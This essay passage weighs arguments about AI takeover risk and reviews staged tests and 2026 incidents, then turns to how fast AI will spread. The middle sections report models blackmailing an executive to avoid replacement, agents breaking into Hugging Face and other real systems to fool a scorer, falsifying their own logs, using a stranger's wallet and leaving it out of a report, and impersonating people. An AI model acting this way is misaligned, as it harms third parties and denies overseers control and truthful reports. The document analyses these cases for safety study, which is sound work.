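Faces are an easier case, however. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, but it is much harder to check what an AI values. Another reader pointed out that an AI would have to infer our values from our behaviour, which includes many mistakes. A network that draws ordinary faces also stays close to its training examples, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever scores highest, and a small error in what the AI learned may give the highest score to some bizarre outcome. Grace's optimism about small errors therefore depends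 partly on her doubts about maximisers.

Even an AI with bad values might have no reason to seize power, especially if its goals are short-term. Grace notes that taking over the universe might help her find romance, but it would be far too difficult and take too many resources to be worth considering. She accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI, but thinks nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals.

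Her most surprising objection comes from replacing "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that don't match human values, and they can do things no individual could. If the argument worked for AI, it should apparently also show that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations cause serious problems, but few people regard them as an extinction risk.

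The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who would mostly refuse to help kill everyone, including themselves. Grace anticipates this and says the argument about AI then has to mention this difference between AI and corporations. She is right. Pessimists have to show that AIs would be powerful and have the wrong goals, and also that the AIs would no longer depend on human workers, customers and officials who could refuse to cooperate.

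Grace doubts that intelligence alone would make an AI so independent. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American can order drinks from across the oceans because of other people's discoveries. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. But Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, so a large group of them could still compete very well. She concludes that existential risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

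### Is the prediction of doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues also argue that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory until it was too late. Millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence against their theory because they think friendly behaviour reveals little about motives. Barnett and colleagues respond that a theory compatible with any behaviour explains nothing, and they compare it to theology.

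Taken literally, "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is falsifiable, because it would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But running that test would kill everyone if the claim were true.

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* answers the accusation with a parable about a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, whose spokesman promises that investors will get back all their money and more. A sceptic thinks the company is a fraud but can't say whether it will collapse within two years, so the spokesman calls the sceptic's theory unfalsifiable. The sceptic is still right to keep his money, because a Ponzi scheme has to pay its early investors to attract new ones. But the pessimists can't be nearly as sure that they know how a superintelligence would turn on its makers, because nobody has seen it happen, whereas we have seen many Ponzi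 schemes and an auditor can check the accounts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction above 50%, responded to an earlier version of Barnett's complaint. He argued that if two theories predict the same observations up to a certain date, nothing observed before then can favour one over the other, so each is as unfalsifiable as its rival. For example, if optimists and pessimists both expect today's chatbots to be helpful, helpful chatbots aren't evidence for either side. Barnett can still consider doom unlikely, but he needs a reason other than unfalsifiability.

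A critic replied that, by the usual definition, a theory can be falsifiable even if its opposite is not. For example, Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he will never return, but no single day without his return refutes the theory that he will return someday. Kokotajlo answered that each such day is still slight evidence against a return.

Suppose a pessimist is 60% confident that training gives AI systems dangerous aims. She thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will catch an AI plotting next year, which would raise her confidence to 90%. If they catch nothing, her confidence should fall to 52.5%, because her confidence now has to equal the weighted average of what she expects to believe later (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 52.5% = 60%). Anyone who counts a discovered plot as evidence of dangerous aims must therefore count a year of careful searching that finds no plot as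 at least weak evidence against them.

Optimists have to follow the same rule. Yudkowsky and Soares cite incidents in which AIs blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. Researchers can check whether it is rare. But if good behaviour counts against the pessimists and bad behaviour only shows that AIs resemble us, the optimists' theory is also compatible with nearly anything. Human-like aims may not be very reassuring either because, as one commenter pointed out, a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be a disaster too.

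*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, whose author is optimistic about alignment, agrees that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but says this doesn't make them wrong. People's estimates of the risk depend heavily on how likely they thought doom was to begin with and how much they trust theory compared with observation.

### What would separate the two theories

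An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can usually also predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand. But an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it, as when we predict that Stockfish will win a chess game without being able to predict its moves. Even so, the two accounts of training seem to imply different things about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

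| What researchers can examine | If training mostly produces the aims developers reward | If training mostly produces unpredictable drives |
|---|---|---|
| Situations very unlike training | Behaviour stays close to what developers rewarded | Behaviour departs from it, even in highly capable models |
| The causes of bad behaviour | Faults in the data, rewards or instructions | Persistent aims that nobody can trace to these sources |
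| Models that believe nobody is watching | They behave much as they do in tests | They behave worse |
| Models able to resist some attempts to correct them | They usually accept correction | They resist or hide their aims when they can |

The causes of an AI's bad behaviour can be hard to classify. When the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", Yudkowsky and Soares counted it as evidence of alien drives. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces the instructions that allegedly caused this, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support well. If those instructions were the cause, developers could find and remove the fault, as optimists would expect. But the developers presumably didn't expect Grok to take the instructions that far, which fits the pessimists' view that training has unpredictable results.

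Researchers would learn more from observing models that believe nobody is watching, but only if they can tell what a model believes. If a model might suspect a test, they would have to examine the network itself. Gyges points out that researchers can read an AI's internal state directly, which they can't do with a human brain. They still have to work out what the numbers mean. If they learned to do that reliably, they could look for hidden aims without waiting for an AI to act on them.

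## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

Until 2026, most of the evidence that AI systems might turn against people came from tests that researchers had staged. That year, AI agents broke into several real organisations and tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. These incidents test the rival theories better than chatbots' politeness does, because the agents had chances to do harm and sometimes took them.

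### Blackmail and deception in staged tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which language models managed the email of a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made this threat in 96% of runs, and models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek made it in 79% to 96%.

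*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's account. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested were sometimes willing to do things like blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to take actions that could kill someone. Anthropic attributed this to strategic reasoning rather than confusion. Anthropic knew of no such case outside testing at the time.

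The scenario was very contrived. It put a threat and a guilty secret side by side in a handful of emails, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may just have continued the story. But when Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, the model resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. That difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was just playing along with a story. Pessimists would expect it from a model that behaves better when it thinks people are watching, although the runs in which the model suspected a test may have differed in other ways too.

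In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions by AI models, such as withholding information that a user would want. To reduce such actions, they trained OpenAI's o3 model to recall rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this possibility, and more common when they made them less aware of it. So some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at spotting tests, and nobody knows how much.

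### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sealed environment. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof.

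Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed, and some found that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store. From there they reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private collections of code. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

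There had been signs since May, when agents began leaving each other notes. An alarm went off on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store, so it wiped the store, fixed the fault and restarted the tests. Agents had a new message board running within about a day.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the main message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

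The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

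Investigators could read the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and it showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, although it was probably helping with the attack. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

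The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of them succeeded on a small scale. They did this to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people.

Nobody disputes that the break-in happened, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, though it and the investigators agreed on the questions. It could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online post of the report, wanted neutral investigators to get the kind of access that American accident investigators have after a plane crash. The investigators also had too much text to read in six days,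 so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. The model often sided with the agents whose records it read, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

### Breaches in other companies' tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the resulting review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests meant they did have it. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

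The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had first reasoned that publishing it would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, a research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

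In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that AI agents had taken actions it had not approved against real people or organisations during a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 unapproved actions across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

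In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The person it was pressuring refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent persistently using potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without being told to.

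In some runs, AISI's faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also failed to tell the agents how they could use the internet, as OpenAI pointed out in its own account. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI could not establish when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

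### Incidents that came to light later

Several more cases emerged in the autumn. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure policy. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents "critical", and it had taken months to discover them.

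One of OpenAI's models had to build a practice trading application and needed tokens for a test version of the Ethereum network, where they have no real value. According to Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, it found a stranger's digital wallet it could access. It considered whether using the wallet would be unethical, decided that the owner seemed to have abandoned it, and used it. It left all of this out of its final report. This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out on 25 September.

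In October Trajectory Labs, a testing company, asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, they tried to break in and posed as Epoch employees and auditors. Within three hours they had sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards on, but Epoch has not confirmed the model. The company suspended its safety tests on 2 November.

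On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to it. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour may have come from safety training that teaches models to resist prompt injections (instructions that attackers hide in text that an AI will read).

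### Were the agents hostile?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper's conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He is right, since OpenAI's agents spent days inside systems they should not have been in before anyone at the company understood what was happening. But losing control of a system does not mean that the system is hostile.

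Wijk and colleagues describe agents at Hugging Face that wrote their plans down openly and worried about an automated grader. We might expect agents that wanted power for its own sake to hide from people instead, keep their access for later or copy themselves somewhere safe. One of the main organisers was looking for a way to tamper with its own task through Hugging Face's systems. It apparently stopped looking when its helpers found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's own analysis, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic likewise found no sign in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own.

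AI companies would rather report an accident than a rebellion. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work, but it acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with AI companies influenced some decisions about how to write the report. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This sounds like rebellion, but an agent might also remove such a rule because it stood in the way of a task.

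A clever schemer would avoid getting caught in these ways, so the incidents can't rule out hidden hostility in other models. The break-in resembles the warning shots Carlsmith expected, since the agents were clumsy and took things that did not belong to them, but they did so to get a pass mark.

### Cheating to finish the task

OpenAI attributes the break-in largely to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. The evidence for this is good. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

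OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one exercise, a model that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received full reward. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic thinks its own incidents had more to do with faulty test set-ups than with misaligned models. That is fair for the runs where the model believed everything was simulated, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it knew was real.

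This partly supports the optimists, who predicted that people would be able to trace bad behaviour to faults in the data, rewards or instructions. OpenAI largely did so in the Hugging Face case, although only afterwards.

But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require the AI to be malicious, and the break-in looks like a small version of the side effects they fear. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. By its count, 97 cited getting information about the scorer, and 66 cited getting credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. This is instrumental convergence, because credentials are useful whatever the task is. The agents took far more power than anyone had given them, even though their goals were very modest.

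Modest goals also limit the damage. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no use for Hugging Face, or anything else, once the test is over. The argument for extinction requires that capable agents will override people's rules to achieve their goals, and that those goals will be unlimited. The incidents support the first claim but not the second.

Reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did, because many of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent with most of its time left hesitated to end its run for an experiment, until other agents urged it on and it decided that the sacrifice was "rational". The classifier found that 21 of the 100 agents wanted to help their peers or return a favour. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an official tool, but it hadn't meant to teach them loyalty to every agent they came across.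 It believes that they carried the habit of teamwork over to situations where it had given them no such tool.

This resembles the ice cream example. Barnett's point that a clever AI may gain little power in a world full of clever AIs is also relevant here, and it is reassuring if the AIs compete or keep one another in check. But these agents had separate tasks and no instruction to help each other, and within hours they were working together against the rules.

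### Are these human faults?

Barnett and colleagues argued in 2025 that bad behaviour by AI is rare, and human rather than alien when it occurs. Many of the excuses in the later incidents are familiar. The agent with the wallet decided that nobody would miss the money, Mythos 5 found reasons to dismiss an inconvenient suspicion, and the agents at Hugging Face noted that everyone else was doing it. All of these excuses appear many times in the human writing used to train such systems.

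Yet none of the agents told anyone, and a group of people would probably have behaved differently in at least this important way. If 1,200 students found a message board for cheating in an exam, and 700 of them used it to organise a burglary, somebody would almost certainly tell a teacher, because people fear punishment and have friends and principles outside the group. This matters for Grace's comparison with corporations, whose human staff can refuse to take part in a crime or report it. The agents could also refuse, but very few did.

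Imitation is also hard to test as an explanation for a model's behaviour, because people have done nearly everything at some time. A fault learned from people can still be harmful when the model that has it can run as a thousand copies at once.

### How rare is such behaviour?

The answer depends heavily on which runs we count.

| Runs or agents counted | How many overstepped | Share |
|---|---|---|
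| Anthropic's review: 141,006 test runs | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI's exercise: 122 runs with seven models | 10 | 8% |
| The Mythos 5 runs in that exercise: 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Agents already on OpenAI's message board when the attack began: 533 | More than 480 | Over 90% |

Anthropic's figure works out at about one run in 23,500, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those runs probably never gave the model a reason to attack a real system. The agents on the message board, by contrast, were there because they were already looking for ways to cheat, and they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Those episodes could still be a small share of all runs, because OpenAI alone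 has searched the records of millions.

Barnett and colleagues are still right about ordinary use, where AISI also saw no clear sign of similar activity, but they are wrong about agents that have a very hard task, a lot of time and weak supervision. Such behaviour was common in some models under those conditions, and companies will want to use agents under the same conditions for their most valuable work.

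A low rate is also less reassuring when agents can share what they find. One agent set up the main message board, and one agent found the stolen passwords and keys that the others then used.

### Signs of improvement

Some fixes seem to work well. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and reports that the models' tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI, which has a reputation to restore, and a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven. If Trajectory Labs is right about which model it was testing, the Gemini agents attacked Epoch AI with their built-in safeguards on, although they had been ordered never to give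 up, which strongly encourages misbehaviour.

Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern in its three incidents, because the newest model was the only one that stopped when it realised its target was real. But it warns against reading much into three cases that nobody designed as a comparison. AISI's results don't fit the pattern well. Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 but committed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in nearly as many runs, and the five other models committed none in 44 combined runs. Such large differences between models suggest that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, which is better news than if every capable model behaved like Mythos 5.

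### What tests can't tell us about much stronger systems

Models can behave better or worse when they suspect a test, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. In the blackmail experiment, Claude behaved better when it thought the situation was a test. In Anthropic's accidental breaches, models attacked real companies because they thought the companies were fake. More realistic tests will reduce the problem of models behaving better because they suspect a test, but may make them more likely to mistake real targets for fake ones by teaching them that realistic things are often fake.

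Researchers understood the agents at Hugging Face as well as they did because the agents wrote down their reasoning. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this written reasoning during training, so training is less likely to teach models to disguise it. If more capable models learned to write misleading reasoning, or to do without it, investigators would lose their best evidence about motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers study the motives behind the most serious incidents and how training produced them. The August investigation did not examine how training produced the agents' motives, or whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance.

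More tests would help only up to a point. If a developer runs a million independent tests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about three in a million. A model that then carries out a billion similar tasks could still fail up to 3,000 times. The calculation also holds only for tasks that resemble the tests. None of the agents in 2026 had a realistic chance of overpowering humanity, so their behaviour can't show what a system would do if it had one.

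## Will AI change the world quickly or slowly?

The danger from the successors of the 2026 agents would depend partly on how soon much stronger systems arrive and how quickly people come to rely on them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters instead predict that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and soon become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

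Narayanan and Kapoor mostly study hospitals, courts and ordinary firms, while the AI Futures Project focuses mainly on what happens inside a few AI companies.

### The case for a slow transition

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", they mean that it has to go through the same stages as earlier inventions before it changes much. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. A better language model does nothing for a hospital until somebody builds a product with it, the staff learn to use the product, and the hospital reorganises its work. Economists call the last two steps diffusion. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk that is also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

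| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and new ones may need more computing power |
| Products | An AI code editor | Developers have to make the AI reliable, and much of what it needs to know is not written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People have to change their habits and learn the risks |
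| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

At the product stage, the main obstacle is the harm that mistakes can do in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better software lets the car drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this has taken more than two decades because developers can't let unsafe software learn on millions of public roads.

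Hospitals have good reason to be careful too. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

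Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Better motors alone would not have solved this, because factory owners also had to redesign the whole building around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

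Narayanan and Kapoor think people have used AI less intensively than the headlines suggest. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Personal computers spread more slowly, reaching only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market models, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

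Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will suddenly make human work worthless. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't do yet. The two expect a growing share of that work to be telling AIs what to do and checking that they do it.

### Will the boldest users set the pace?

The AI Futures Project thinks this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the least cautious will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people never asked their employers for permission. An old prediction tool needed a contract, technicians and training sessions, but anybody can question a chatbot as they would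 a junior colleague.

These figures are weaker evidence against the slow view than they seem, because they count everyone who uses AI for a given kind of work, even rarely. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still examines the patient and signs the prescription. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that nearly every doctor uses AI and still expect medicine to change slowly.

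The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of influence, since Amazon is influential even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. A government aide could take a tariff formula from a chatbot in a single session. The group suspects that something like this happened in the United States in 2025, though the government denied it. This is a fair point about important decisions, but most of the economy consists of time-consuming work, and AI can't transform that work without doing much of it.

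Chatbot use also offers evidence for both sides. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports Narayanan's observation that on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users chose its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Narayanan took this as proof that habits change more slowly than technology. But use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to a thinking model automatically when a question seems to need one. Some of what looks like human inertia is therefore bad product design, which a company can fix in one update, although reorganising an institution such as a hospital takes longer.

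The two sides also disagree about whether the speed limits are permanent. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project sees no law of nature that requires AI to take two decades. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than a person does, and expects this to improve. The comparison understates how much learning driving takes, because a teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move, but it does show that today's limit needn't last. Even an AI that learned very efficiently would face some delays. It might need fewer patients to test a cancer drug, for example, but measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

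Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but points out that smooth progress can still become very fast.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor responded with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They wrote that even if AI learned to improve itself, improving its own design would not remove external obstacles such as outdated institutions. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the harm caused by the delay.

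Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their theory that AI is a "normal technology", because the theory is about AI's effects rather than its abilities. Benchmarks therefore can't test the theory, but it still makes predictions. When the AI Futures Project asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. A rapid rise in productivity, or large job losses across many industries at once, would be strong evidence against the theory.

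### A simple model of an intelligence explosion

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so progress keeps speeding up. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an explosion isn't guaranteed, because each new discovery might be harder to make than the last.

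As a simple model, suppose the number of computer chips stays fixed and AI does all the research on AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a day. But the next improvement may take more research to find. Let *r* be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

For the software to double, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the previous one. The AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, so the time the next one takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*). The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

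| *r* | Effort compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 2 years and 2 months |

If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates because the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and if it is below 1, progress continues but slows down. At *r* = 1.5 the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 29 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can double that efficiency only once more. The model doesn't show whether such limits would stop progress after a twofold improvement or a millionfold one.

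### How large is *r*?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of about 1 for *r*. It starts from an estimate that developers need only a third as much computing power each year to train a model of a given ability, so software efficiency triples. Staff at leading AI companies and the supply of chips for experiments have also each grown about threefold a year. If research effort and software efficiency grow at the same rate, *r* is 1.

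Small errors matter most at this value. Cunningham and colleagues also cite other estimates of yearly efficiency gains: 2.5-fold for the largest models, or tenfold when all parts of development are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 0.8 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, so the estimates are compatible with either a slowdown or an explosion.

A formal model can make such guesses look firmer than they are. One commenter worried that readers of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, might mistake its careful presentation for evidence that its estimates were well founded. The model is still useful for working out what would have to be true for progress to accelerate, but it can't make up for missing data.

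The most serious objection to the simple model is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of running experiments, an AI that thinks infinitely fast would only halve the total time. If the number of chips stayed fixed, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use them.

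Better researchers might reduce the wait by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had tried to measure how easily extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive. Hans Gundlach and others found that much past progress in software had mainly helped very large models. If that remains true, a company that stopped buying chips would soon stop benefiting from new ideas. But developers may have favoured such ideas because they expected to have more chips, and might look for others if they didn't.

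The simple model leaves out a slower cycle, in which better AI earns more money and the money pays for more chips. This cycle could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not, but building chip factories, power stations and data centres takes years.

### Abilities have grown faster than measured output

METR tries to measure AI progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR gave a horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. In May 2026, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least four doublings in little more than a year. METR also said that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours,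 so we can't tell from its chart whether progress has sped up since.

A model that fails half the time is of limited use to a business. The tasks a model can complete almost every time are much shorter than those it completes half the time, which is one reason products can lag behind test results.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the index rises with computing power implies that developers would otherwise have needed about 12 times as much training computation to gain those 16 points.

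The effects on the economy have been much smaller so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that economic growth in the United States was average and unemployment was low. He added that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace.

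But economic statistics can miss real benefits. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, and experiments suggest that people value chatbots at much more than they pay for them. Gross domestic product leaves out most of that extra value. Electricity also took a long time to raise productivity much, so weak figures now are little evidence of what AI will do in the 2030s.

Software is where AI has spread fastest, and even there output has risen less than activity.

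- Anthropic reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high.
- Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- An influential trial that METR published in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

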